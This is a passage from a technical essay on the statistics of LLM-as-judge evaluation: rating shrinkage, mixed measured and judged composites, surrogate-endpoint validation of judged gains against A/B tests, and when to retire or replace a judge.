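where P is the chance that A is really better and η is the judge's reliability, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. A 200-point lead should win 76% of matches. If η is 0.9, the judge will award only 71%, and an ordinary Elo calculation would shrink the lead to about 154 points. Crowd-BT undoes this shrinkage. It cannot undo favouritism, because Artificial Analysis fits a single reliability for each type of comparison, whichever systems are competing.

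The synthetic matches get no such adjustment, on the grounds that a fixed comparison decides them rather than a judge. But the comparison uses rubric verdicts given by models, so any error in those verdicts passes straight into the rating. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes the rubric checks as "objective", which could easily lead a reader to count them as measured.

Ratings also don't show how well a model performs in absolute terms. When AA-Briefcase launched, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate but passed every check on only 3% of tasks. A rating shows that it beat the other models, but not how often its work was fully correct.

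To fit the rating into an index of percentages, Artificial Analysis uses

component score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000,

limited to between 0 and 1. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1,796 on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, so its component score is 64.8%. At a weight of 15%, this contributes 9.7 points to the index, and every 133 Elo points are worth one index point. The divisor of 2,000 works like a second importance weight. With 1,500 instead, the same lead in Elo would count for a third more.

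This matters at the top of the table, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57 when version 5 launched. GPT-6 Astra is not among the 15 highest-rated models on AA-Briefcase, the lowest of which is rated 1,653. If its rating is below that, this one component gives Claude Opus 5.5 an advantage of at least (1,796 − 1,653) / 133, or about 1.1 index points, which is roughly its whole lead. Without AA-Briefcase, the two models would be about level or in the opposite order. Rounding and later changes in the ratings make this approximate. The lead here depends on how model judges score business documents, although a program-checked component could also decide a one-point lead.

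Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. Ratings depend on the matches played, so each new model could otherwise change the totals of the old ones. The drawback of freezing is that two ratings can come from different dates and sets of opponents. Raschka (2026), who copies the scores into a gallery of models, found in *AA Intelligence Index* that a total recomputed from the published components can differ from the official one because the ratings are frozen. A team that wants to try other weights should use the frozen ratings if it can get them.

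### Ranking a measured system against a judged one

The Intelligence Index at least grades every model by the same methods. The more serious error is to use a measured result for one system and a judge's score for another in the same component.

Suppose two agents, System A and System B, have the same coding score, and the composite gives coding and problem solving equal weight. System A has been in use for months, so the company knows from its records that it solves 64% of problems. System B is new and has only a judge's score for problem solving. It actually solves 60%, but the judge from the 400-case example (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70) passes 66% of its cases.

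| | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (measured) | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| Problems truly solved | 64 | 60 | A |
| Judge's score for problems solved | 68.4 | 66 | A |
| True composite | 67 | 65 | A by 2 |
| Both judged | 69.2 | 68 | A by 1.2 |
| A measured, B judged | 67 | 68 | B by 1 |

The judge overrates both agents and isn't biased towards System B, but only System B gets the benefit. New systems are usually the ones without real data, so a lenient judge will tend to make a company's latest version look like its best, while a harsh judge will tend to make nothing new look worth deploying.

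Using the judge for both systems restores the right order here, but it won't always, because it removes only the bias that the two systems share. If their biases were unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two judged scores would have an error of 8.5 points, compared with 6 for one judged score and one exact measurement. Once the judge's average leniency has been removed, judging both systems is more precise only if their biases have a correlation above 0.5. Two versions of one agent may well meet that condition, but Fiedler's biology results show that two developers' models may not. In that case, the only good remedy is to get real labels for System B.

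### How to report a mixed composite

Each component of a composite score should use the same type of source for every system being compared. If System A has both a measured result and a judge's score, and System B has only a judge's score, the ranking should use the judge's score for both. System A's measured result can appear beside it. If the judge has never graded System A, the company should leave the component out of the comparison and say so.

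The composite should also carry its *measured share*:

measured share = Σ wᵢ × (1 − judge's evidential weight on component i).

A component counts fully toward the measured share if only a program has measured it, and not at all if only a judge has scored it. If problem solving has an importance weight of 50% and 14% of the evidence for it comes from the judge, that component adds 43 points (86% of 50) to the measured share. The share has to be calculated separately for each system because it can differ between them. In Raschka's gallery, for example, some totals are estimates that Artificial Analysis published before it had tested the model independently, and these have a lower measured share than the index as a whole.

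Readers learn more from separate subtotals for measured and judged components than from the share alone. The index's category scores are close to such subtotals. Science uses only tests and the CritPt grading server, while judges decide all of the general category and 80% of knowledge work. Raschka gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0, from category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Most of the total therefore comes from categories where judges do most of the grading. This doesn't show that the judges were lenient, because the science tasks may be harder.

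Finally, the report should show how the ranking changes with other weights. Take two systems with these subtotals:

| | Measured subtotal | Judged subtotal | Composite, 40% measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 62 | 70 | 66.8 |
| System D | 58 | 75 | 68.2 |

System C is 4 points ahead of System D on the measured components and 5 points behind on the judged ones. Their composite scores are equal when the measured components have 5 / (4 + 5), or about 56%, of the weight. It would therefore be useful to report that System D leads at the chosen weights but would fall behind if the measured components counted for more than 56%. Readers who trust the judge less, or care more about what the programs measure, can then draw their own conclusion.

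### Missing scores and sensitivity analysis

The OECD and JRC handbook was written for indices that compare countries, where missing data are common. It uses the term *imputation* for filling a gap with an estimate, and using a judge's score in place of a measured result is a form of this. The handbook describes three ways to handle a gap: leave out the incomplete record, fill in one value, or fill in many plausible values in turn.

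Filling in a single value for a missing score makes the composite's interval too narrow, because the usual formulas treat that value as known. It is still the most tempting option, because the table looks complete and the formulas run. *Multiple imputation* corrects the interval by drawing many values from the range of possible ones, calculating the composite for each and measuring how much the results vary.

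The company could draw System B's real success rate from a distribution centred on the judge's 66%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and System A's from one centred on 64%, with a standard error of 2.4 points if that score comes from 400 cases. System B then comes out ahead in about 62% of draws. If earlier audits had shown that the judge's scores were 6 points too high on average, System B's distribution would be centred on 60%, and it would lead in only 27% of draws. Reporting either percentage would show uncertainty that a table with System B in first place leaves out.

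The handbook also discusses why data are missing. Imputation is safest when the gaps are random. A company's gaps are not random, because the systems that lack measured results are the new ones, and a judge tested on older systems is most likely to be wrong about those.

*Sensitivity analysis* then varies all the debatable choices together. The handbook lists choices such as which components to include, how to fill gaps, how to put scores on a common scale and how to weight them. Suppose two choices are in dispute for Systems C and D: whether measured components should count for 40% or 60%, and whether the judge overrates System D by 4 points. The table shows System D's lead.

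| | 40% measured | 60% measured |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores unchanged | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| System D's judged subtotal 4 points lower | −1.0 | −2.0 |

System D leads in only one of the four combinations, which a single composite score would have hidden. The same table shows which dispute matters more. The share of the variance due to one choice is

sensitivity index = variance of the average lead across that choice's options / total variance.

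The average lead is +0.5 with the judge's scores unchanged and −1.5 with the lower subtotal, which gives a variance of 1.0. The averages for the two weightings are +0.2 and −1.2, which gives a variance of 0.49. The total variance is 1.53, so uncertainty about the judge accounts for 65% of it and the choice of weights for 32%. The team would learn more from collecting real labels on System D than from discussing the weights further.

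## How to test whether judged gains predict real gains

Real labels can correct a judge's score for one version of a system, but teams usually want to know whether a change, such as a new prompt, will improve outcomes for customers. A judge can score single conversations well and still be wrong about the effect of a change.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a support agent's conversations, and customers come back within a week after 10% of the passed conversations and 40% of the failed ones. The overall return rate is 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 40%, or 22%. A new prompt then makes the agent add a full list of steps to every reply, and the pass rate rises to 70%. If the return rates for passed and failed conversations stayed the same, the overall rate would fall to 19%. But some customers don't read the long replies to the end, so the return rate for passed conversations rises to 16%. The overall rate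 becomes 0.70 × 16% + 0.30 × 40%, or 23.2%. The judge still separates good conversations from bad ones, but customers come back more often even though the pass rate has risen by ten points.

The judge's accuracy can also differ between versions, as when the three-point drop in sensitivity made a true gain look like a loss. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found a similar effect with 21 coding agents. When four judges also saw an agent's final message, they accepted more faulty code, and the increase was larger for some agents than for others.

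### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with *surrogate endpoints*, which are earlier or cheaper measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as an accepted example. Lowering it has no immediate benefit for patients, but trials have amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. The makers of a new blood-pressure drug therefore only have to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

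In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed four criteria for a valid surrogate:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

The support agent fails the fourth criterion because customers whose conversations passed came back more often under the new prompt. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, this criterion is hard to confirm in a single trial, mainly because of low statistical power.

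The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats, which doctors believed they should suppress after a heart attack to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this between 1986 and 1989 with more than 1,700 patients, and found that the drugs increased deaths. One of them, encainide, often caused other rhythm disturbances. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses drugs of this kind to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

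Researchers therefore compare the effects of treatments across many trials. In cancer research, the surrogate is often the time until the disease progresses, and the true outcome is survival. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* distinguishes two kinds of correlation. A patient-level correlation shows whether patients whose disease progresses later also live longer. A trial-level correlation shows whether treatments that delay progression more also extend life more, and its strength is called *trial-level surrogacy*. If it is strong enough, researchers can calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate at which they can expect an effect on survival.

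### Learning from past experiments

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, applies this approach to AI systems by treating each past A/B test as one trial. For each change, the team needs the judged gain from its evaluation and the real gain from the A/B test.

Prentice's criteria cannot replace this comparison. Suppose the judge's score fully explains the outcome within every experiment, but a higher score leads to more solved problems in half of the experiments and fewer in the other half. Every experiment meets the criteria, but the team cannot use a judged gain to predict whether the next change will help.

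Schultzberg's method makes four assumptions:

1. The past changes and the next one come from the same class, such as prompt edits to one agent.
2. The errors in the judged and real gains average zero and are unrelated to each other.
3. The team knows the standard error of each gain.
4. The true gains follow a joint normal distribution, so the relationship between them is a straight line with even scatter.

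The first is the strongest, and the last is a simplification that Schultzberg does not defend as realistic.

The strength of trial-level surrogacy is

R² = covariance² / (variance of judged gains × variance of real gains),

the share of the variation in real gains that judged gains account for. Noise in either measurement inflates the variances and makes R² look too small. Because the errors are unrelated, they don't change the covariance on average. The correction is therefore to subtract the average squared standard error from each variance.

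In Schultzberg's running example, a support team has 200 past experiments. The standard deviation is 2 points for true judged gains and 0.3 points for real gains. The standard error is 1 point for a judged gain and 0.3 points for a real one.

| | Observed | Noise | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of judged gains | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of real gains | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Covariance | 0.465 | 0 | 0.465 |
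| R² | 0.24 | | 0.60 |

Without the correction, the team might discard a useful judge. The corrected figure is still rough. In simulations with 200 experiments, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the corrected figure was typically off by 0.17 and the uncorrected figure by 0.37.

### When to release a change without an A/B test

The team can now predict the real gain from a new judged gain:

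predicted real gain = average real gain + slope × (judged gain − average judged gain),

where

slope = covariance / (true variance of judged gains + squared standard error of the new judged gain).

The formula includes the noise again here because the new judged gain is uncertain. In the example, the slope is 0.465 / (4 + 1), or 0.093, and past gains averaged 0.05 points when real and 0.5 points when judged. A judged gain of 2 points therefore predicts a real gain of 0.05 + 0.093 × 1.5, or 0.19 points. The standard deviation around this prediction is 0.22 points, so there is about a 19% chance that the change does not help.

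If the team accepts a risk of at most 10%, it can release a change without an A/B test when the judged gain is at least 2.94 points, a threshold called the surrogate threshold effect. It can drop a change without a test when the judged gain is −3.02 points or lower, because the chance that the change would have helped is then at most 10%. Changes with judged gains between these two values need an A/B test.

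| R² | Judged gain needed for release (points) | Released untested | Dropped untested | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with a judge whose R² is 0.9, more than half of the changes still have to be tested. A more precise evaluation lowers the release threshold somewhat. With an R² of 0.6, halving the standard error of the judged gain lowers the threshold to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

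The 10% limit applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Most released changes are above the threshold, so only about 5% of them fail to help when R² is 0.6. That share rises toward 10% if the team revises each change until it just passes.

### How many past experiments the method needs

These thresholds assume the team knows the true relationship. A team that estimates it may set the threshold too low. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 experiment histories of each size, with an R² of 0.6 and a risk limit of 5%.

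| Past experiments | Average share of releases that failed to help | Histories whose rule exceeded the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

The worst history led to a failure rate of 16.8%. A team therefore needs a few hundred comparable experiments, and a team with 100 should set a stricter limit than the risk it is willing to take. At 50 comparable experiments a year, collecting 200 would take four years.

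Adding other kinds of change to reach the number faster can make the rule worse. Schultzberg simulated one class resembling prompt edits, with an R² of 0.72, and one resembling model swaps, with an R² of 0.02. Combining the classes gave an R² of 0.27, which describes neither. At a 5% limit, the combined rule released 9.8% of the model swaps untested, and 10.6% of those releases failed to help. A rule for model swaps alone would have required a judged gain of 13.5 points and sent all of them to A/B tests. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with surrogates that work for one class of treatment but not another.

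A hidden group of changes with a weaker link between judged and real gains is harder to deal with. When a fifth of the simulated changes belonged to such a group, the estimate of R² was nearly right, but 26% of releases failed to help, although the limit was 10%.

### A test on news headlines

Schultzberg also applied the method to real A/B tests from Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the real outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After exclusions, 183 tests remained.

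The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise does not explain the low value, since it would have reduced the uncorrected R² by only about a third. The release threshold was 134 points, more than the largest possible gain of 100, so under the rule every headline went to an A/B test.

The rule should behave this way when the judge is uninformative, but the result is weak evidence about judges in general. A clear headline may get fewer clicks than one that withholds the point, so the judge was measuring something other than clicks. The R² of 0.6 in the support example is an assumption, and Schultzberg has no real data on changes to an AI system.

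### Predicting A/B test winners from screenshots

Dooskin's study of web pages addresses a simpler question about real experiments, namely which version won. The new version won 76% of the 337 tests in its catalogue that had a recorded winner. Always choosing the new version would score about 75–85% on curated catalogues like this one, because companies build versions they expect to win and curators like to show successes. A judge that just prefers the changed page gets the same score but doesn't help decide which changes to release.

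Cohen's κ removes this advantage. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a κ of 0.14 on 330 tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 150 tests with statistically significant results, κ was 0.11, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.26, so the judge may have done no better than chance on them.

The researchers tried several improvements under rules they set in advance. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was equivalent to the smaller one within their set margin, and a redesigned prompt failed its test.

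Abstention looked more promising at first. The judge voted 16 to 20 times on each test, and the researchers counted only the tests on which at least 80% of the votes agreed. This left 49% of the tests, with a κ of 0.31 (0.03 to 0.56) on the significant ones. They labelled this result only "exploratory".

In a preregistered follow-up, the researchers applied a stricter rule, which required a unanimous vote, to 109 other tests. The judge made a prediction on 33 of them, of which the new version had won 31. It was right in 25 of the 33 cases (75.8%), while always choosing the new version would have been right in 93.9%. The judge chose the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both of the old version's wins. κ was −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00). They had calculated that they would need about 140 predictions to confirm the earlier result, so 33 were too few to settle the question.

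Abstention was at least consistent. The judge was unanimous on 28% of the original tests and 30% of the later ones, and on 31 tests where it had also been unanimous in an earlier run, it made the same choice every time. But 16 of its votes carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Two different models agreed with each other much more (κ = 0.74) than with the real winners (κ of about 0.2).

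Fifteen human specialists did no better than the models. They each judged 50 tests and were right 48.5% of the time, although they agreed with one another fairly well (κ of 0.53). Models and specialists may hold the same beliefs about what makes a good web page, in which case adding more judges of either kind would not help much.

### What one successful launch can show

Companies more often report a single launch in which live results matched the judge. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes one at an Amazon shopping service in India, where customers often type Hindi words in Latin script. The team tried two ways of having a language model rewrite searches into standard English. Both translated the searches and corrected mistakes, but the second kept Indian terms such as "kurti". Before launch, the team estimated the share of relevant products among the top four results, using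 a prediction-powered estimate (λ = 0.95) that combined 100 searches labelled by people with 8,400 that had only a judge's verdicts.

| | Existing search | Translation | Translation with Indian terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Raw judge score | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Corrected estimate | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Change in daily sales in the A/B test | – | +4.07% | +1.74% |

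(The team altered the relevance figures to hide the real levels, so only the differences matter.)

The corrected estimate ranked the versions in the same order as sales, while the raw judge score narrowly favoured the version with Indian terms. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, presents the A/B test as confirmation of the predicted ranking, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The team calculated six versions of the relevance measure, and the corrected estimate put plain translation first in only three of them. The 100 human labels alone put it first in all six, so the judge was not needed to choose the winner. The live version with Indian terms also included an extra word-correction step, and the sales figures have no uncertainty intervals.

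Even a clear match would be limited evidence. Three systems can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match the live order one time in six. A launch like this still shows that the chosen version worked, and it adds two pairs of judged and real gains to a longer record.

The choice of control group also limits what a launch can show about the judge. Netflix used model judges to check short explanations of why it had recommended a title. Its system rewrote rejected explanations up to three times and dropped those that still failed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week A/B test with tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Both gains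 were statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the explanations helped a little, but no group saw explanations that the judges had not checked, so the gains might have been the same without the judges. Kong and colleagues say that agreement with human reviewers is necessary but not sufficient for users to benefit.

A judge can also be right about the overall gain but wrong about one type of request. *SkillChain* (2026) tested an image-based shopping assistant. The judge scored a new version higher, and a one-week A/B test confirmed that it was better. But on one of five request types, the judge's scores showed almost no gain, although human reviewers strongly preferred the new version. A team that relied on the judge might have dropped that improvement.

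### Evaluations as a filter before experiments

A team can use a judge without trusting it to replace A/B tests. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes evaluations as a filter that comes before experiments. The evaluation verifies that a change does what its developers intended, such as making recommendations more relevant. The experiment then validates that this benefits users. Only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end with the company releasing a change that improved results, so removing weak candidates early could save a lot of testing. (About 64% of tests teach the company something useful, including which ideas don't work.)

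Experiments are also worth keeping because they catch problems that evaluations miss. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics, such as crash rates, session length and retention, that no evaluation had flagged. Schultzberg's rule would not solve this on its own, because it limits risk for only one main outcome. A change could raise the share of solved problems, as predicted, and still make the app crash more often.

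Spotify recommends running the judge on the data from both versions after an experiment to see whether the version it scores higher also did better with users. A large gap between the two results shows where the judge needs improvement. Each experiment also adds a pair of judged and real gains to the record required for Schultzberg's method.

A team that wants to decide on releases before any users see the changes should also save the judged gain from before the experiment, because scores on live conversations may differ from scores on test cases. It should also measure the judged and real gains on different conversations. To do this, it can split each version's users at random, then take the judge's scores from one half and the real outcomes from the other. If both gains come from the same conversations and one version happens to get easier customers, its judge score and its real result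 both rise, which breaks the assumption that the errors in the two gains are unrelated. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors made a true R² of 0.60 look like 0.98, and 11.6% of releases failed to help despite a 10% limit.

### When the judge has already chosen the experiments

Using a judge as a filter complicates later analysis because the record of past experiments then contains mostly changes that the judge rated favourably. Nubank's customer-service agents are an example. Gupta and colleagues report a "strong positive correlation" between judged improvements and customer satisfaction across about ten versions of a card-delivery agent. The two versions with the largest judged improvements raised its satisfaction score by 37 points, while one with little judged improvement barely raised it.

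This is better evidence than a single launch, but the team had already used the judge's scores to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of those. The baseline was also weak, since it could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. A judge that can detect a large improvement, such as letting an agent replace a lost card, may miss a small one, such as a reworded reply. Gupta and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, but even a correlation of 0.8 across ten independent versions would have a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.95.

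After the noise correction, selection can make a judge look more useful, even though the narrower range of judged gains might be expected to make it look less useful. In Schultzberg's example, a team has tested only the changes with above-average judged gains. True judged and real gains each have a variance of 1, the noise in each has a variance of 0.5, and the true R² is 0.60.

| | All changes tested | Only above-average judged gains tested |
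|---|---|---|
| Observed variance of judged gains | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| After subtracting noise of 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| R² before the correction | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| R² after the correction | 0.60 | 2.4, which the method replaces with 1 |

The filter removes much of the noise along with the rejected changes, so subtracting the full 0.50 removes too much. An R² of 2.4 is impossible, and the method's usual fix is to set it to 1, a perfect score. The team would then release too many changes without testing them. If the team knows the exact rule it used to choose which changes to test, it can use a likelihood formula that accounts for the missing ones. But many teams chose informally and can't reconstruct the rule.

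The problem continues once a team releases changes on judged gains alone, because the team no longer measures their real effects. Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period, changes with large judged gains stopped bringing matching real gains, as could happen when developers learn what the judge scores highly. The team went on releasing about 19 changes per period without testing them, and 31% of them failed to help, although the limit was 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to A/B tests revealed this shift in only 1.7% of simulations, because few of the affected changes were tested.

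The remedy is to A/B test a random share of the changes that the rule would release anyway. When the simulated team tested 40% of releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three to four periods after the problem began. These tests don't have to delay a release, because the team can give the change to most users straight away and keep a small group on the old version for comparison.

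## When to retire a judge and how to replace it

Real labels keep arriving after a team starts using a judge, as engineers check more accounts, customers reply or don't, and A/B tests finish. The team then has to decide what to keep using the judge for. It has four options and may choose different ones for different uses.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What the judge still does |
|---|---|---|
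| Replace it in the headline score | Fairly chosen real labels are precise enough on their own | Nothing in the published figure |
| Keep it to sharpen the estimate | Real labels are fairly chosen but scarce | Adds verdicts to the tuned estimate |
| Keep it as an early filter | Real results are too slow or costly to get for every candidate | Chooses what to test next |
| Withdraw it | Its verdicts lead to wrong decisions | Nothing |

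Bias in the judge matters more for some of these decisions than for others. The tuned prediction-powered estimate stays unbiased however lenient the judge is, as long as the team labels a random sample of the cases it is measuring. A filter uses the judge's verdicts directly, so their bias affects what it keeps. A judge that overrates long replies can therefore be harmless in a monthly report that uses the estimate, but it can mislead a team that uses its raw verdicts to choose between two prompts.

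### The remaining-cases rule

A judge can only add information about cases that nobody has labelled. The two-part variance of the tuned estimate, which follows from Dorner and colleagues' formula, was θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M]. The number of judged cases, M, is the n labelled cases plus the N unlabelled ones, so the formula can be rearranged as

variance = θ(1 − θ)/n × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)],

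which gives the rule

share of variance removed = ρ² × share of cases still without a real label.

The judge in the 400-case example had a ρ² of 0.385. The table shows what that judge contributes as the team labels a larger random sample of its 10,400 conversations.

| Labelled cases | Share still unlabelled | Variance removed | Standard error, labels alone (points) | Standard error with judge (points) |
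|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 96% | 37% | 2.45 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| 2,600 | 75% | 29% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 5,200 | 50% | 19% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 9,360 | 10% | 4% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10,400 | 0% | 0% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The judge's practical value falls faster than the percentage of variance it removes. Going from 400 labels to 5,200 halves that percentage, but reduces the improvement in standard error from 0.51 points to 0.07.

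The rule applies to the agent's underlying success rate, the quantity needed to predict next month's performance. If the company only wants to know how many of these 10,400 problems the agent solved, the judge removes 38.5% of the variance at every stage of labelling. But that variance shrinks to zero as the labels approach full coverage, so the judge's contribution does too.

A judge can stay useful for longer when results are reported for small groups of cases. If the conversations fall into 20 equal types of request, labelling half of them gives 260 labels for each type. The judge then reduces the standard error for one type from 3.0 points to 2.7, which may be enough reason to keep it.

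### When upkeep costs more than it buys

At $0.02 a verdict, judging 10,400 conversations costs $208. With 400 labels, the verdicts are worth another 235 labels, or $1,175 at $5 each. That leaves $967 a month for maintaining the prompt, watching for new model versions and regrading old cases. Two or three days of an engineer's time could easily use that up.

A team that already has enough real labels doesn't need a judge for its headline score. Suppose it needs a standard error of 2 points, which takes 600 random labels without the judge and about 377 with it. If its engineers already check 600 random accounts a month for other reasons, the judge saves them no labelling, even though 94% of conversations have no real label. The team can therefore retire the judge from this role before it has full coverage.

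Before retiring a judge, a team has to check how many of the cases it wants to measure have real outcomes. If an outcome takes seven days to arrive, most of last month's conversations have one, but none of this week's do. A team checking whether Monday's release broke something therefore has only the judge's scores. It could reasonably use only real labels in the monthly report and keep a daily chart of judge scores marked "judged".

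### A filter needs a different test

The remaining-cases rule doesn't determine whether to keep a judge as a filter. A filter is used to choose between candidates that have no real results yet, even when the data on last month's agent are complete.

Overall agreement is a poor guide here too. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested judges on choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt. In one pilot, a judge's scores correlated at 0.70 with the reference scores across all answers. Yet it picked the best of four answers only 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and achieved only 2.2% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. A judge can get a high overall correlation by recognising which prompts are easy, but that doesn't help it choose between answers to one prompt.

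*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using judges mainly for screening, not as the final check on high-stakes decisions. It also advises teams to set an acceptable level of agreement in advance, such as a correlation above 0.7. The judge in the pilot had a correlation of about 0.7 but was almost useless for choosing answers. Setting a threshold in advance is good advice, but it should be based on the decision the judge will make. If the judge picks one prompt out of five, the team should measure how much better its picks are than random ones.

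A filter should also let a few rejected candidates through at random. Otherwise the team will never find out if the filter has been rejecting good ones.

### When the judge misleads

A judge's score that rises while real results stay flat is the clearest sign that developers have tuned a system to the judge, deliberately or not. Suppose an agent's raw score goes from 66% to 78% over several releases, but labels on 400 randomly sampled outputs from the first release and 400 from the last both give a success rate of 60%. If the judge's error rates had not changed, the 12-point rise would mean a real gain of 12 / 0.60, or 20 points. Based on the labels, the real change is within about 7 points of zero, so the error rates must have changed.

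If the judge's sensitivity is still 0.90, its specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.40. The old correction would now give a success rate of 80%. The team should withdraw the raw score and the old correction, stop using the judge to choose between versions, and stop training on its verdicts.

The tuned estimate would still be sound if the team calculated it from the new labels, but the judge would improve it little. ρ² has fallen to about 0.13, so the verdicts are worth only about 55 labels, or 275 dollars, and they cost 208 dollars. That cost is reason enough to drop the judge from this role as well.

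If a judge fails an audit but still separates good cases from bad, the team can often fit a new correction and keep using the judge. Retiring it makes more sense when Youden's J is close to zero, when the judge's errors favour one of the systems being compared, or when a new correction soon fails as well.

Some teams have no real results to audit a judge against. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) covers model judges that assess investment arguments, where returns may not be known for a long time. It proposes a protocol that classes verdicts as publishable, qualified or invalid, and produces no leaderboard if its checks fail. The checks look for instability, dependence on which family of models does the judging, and text written to score well with the judge. Failing them is a good reason to withdraw a judge, but passing them doesn't show that the judge can predict returns, which the study treats as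 a separate question.

### Real data that should not replace the judge

Real data can be worse than a judge if they come from unrepresentative cases. Suppose an agent solves 60% of problems, and the only real data come from a survey answered by 5% of the customers whose problem was solved and 20% of the others. With 10,400 customers, the survey gets 1,144 replies and shows a success rate of 27%, with a 95% interval of 25% to 30%. The raw judge score of 66% is much closer to the true 60%. More replies at the same rates would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 27%.

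The judge's grades can reveal this problem because they cover every customer's conversation. The judge would pass 46% of the conversations with customers who replied and 68% of the others, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The tuned estimate would still be far too low, at 37%, because it assumes that the labelled conversations are a random sample. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the right answer of 60% if replying depended only on whether the agent had solved the problem. That is doubtful, because a customer angry enough to answer a survey may also have complained in the conversation, which makes the failure easier for the judge to spot. Calling back 200 customers chosen at random would give better evidence than all 1,144 replies, provided most of the 200 answered.

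Early results can also mislead, because easy cases tend to finish first. Suppose three quarters of faults are simple, and the agent fixes 68% of those and 36% of the complex ones, or 60% overall. If only the simple faults have results after two weeks, the measured rate is 68% at 75% coverage. The remaining-cases rule assumes that the missing cases are like the others, so it would wrongly suggest that the judge hardly matters any more. Until the complex faults have results, the team should publish the measured rate for simple faults separately. For the overall figure, it can use labels from last month's complex faults to correct the judge's score on this month's.

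A complete record can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a company wants to know whether each customer's fault was fixed, and its log shows which customers got in touch again within a week. If 10% of customers with a fixed fault do so, and 70% of the others, then 66% of customers don't get in touch again. The log is a second proxy with the same error rates and bias as the judge in the example, and it needs its own correction. Likewise, a publisher that cared about clear headlines would gain nothing by replacing the judge's clarity ratings in Schultzberg's test with click rates.

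### The handover

A team should write down its conditions for a handover before it compares the two sets of results. Otherwise it will be tempted to switch when the real figure looks better and to wait when it looks worse. The plan below is for the support agent.

| Item | Decision made in advance |
|---|---|
| Target cases | All conversations about technical faults |
| Real label | An engineer checks the account and finds the fault fixed |
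| Condition for switching | At least 600 random labels a month, three months in a row, with every type of fault included |
| Overlap | Both figures, calculated on the same cases, for at least 1,700 cases |
| Past values | Recompute every month for which engineers can still check a random sample |
| Earlier months | Leave as judged, with a marked break |
| Expiry | A judged value lapses after 90 days, or when the judge or agent changes |

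The overlap has to be long enough to measure the gap between the old figure and the new one. For the example judge, the difference between a verdict and a real label has a standard deviation of 0.42, so measuring the average gap to within 2 points requires (1.96 × 0.42 / 0.02)², or about 1,700 cases. If the team labels 600 a month, that takes about three months. The gap applies only to the versions of the agent in use during the overlap, so the team shouldn't subtract it from every earlier value.

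Recomputing past values means measuring them again. An engineer may still be able to tell from an account's history whether a fault was fixed in March. If the history is gone, rereading the March transcripts would give a human opinion of the conversation, which is a different measurement, so it is more honest to mark a break in the series. Judged values that have been replaced stay in the record as "judged, superseded".

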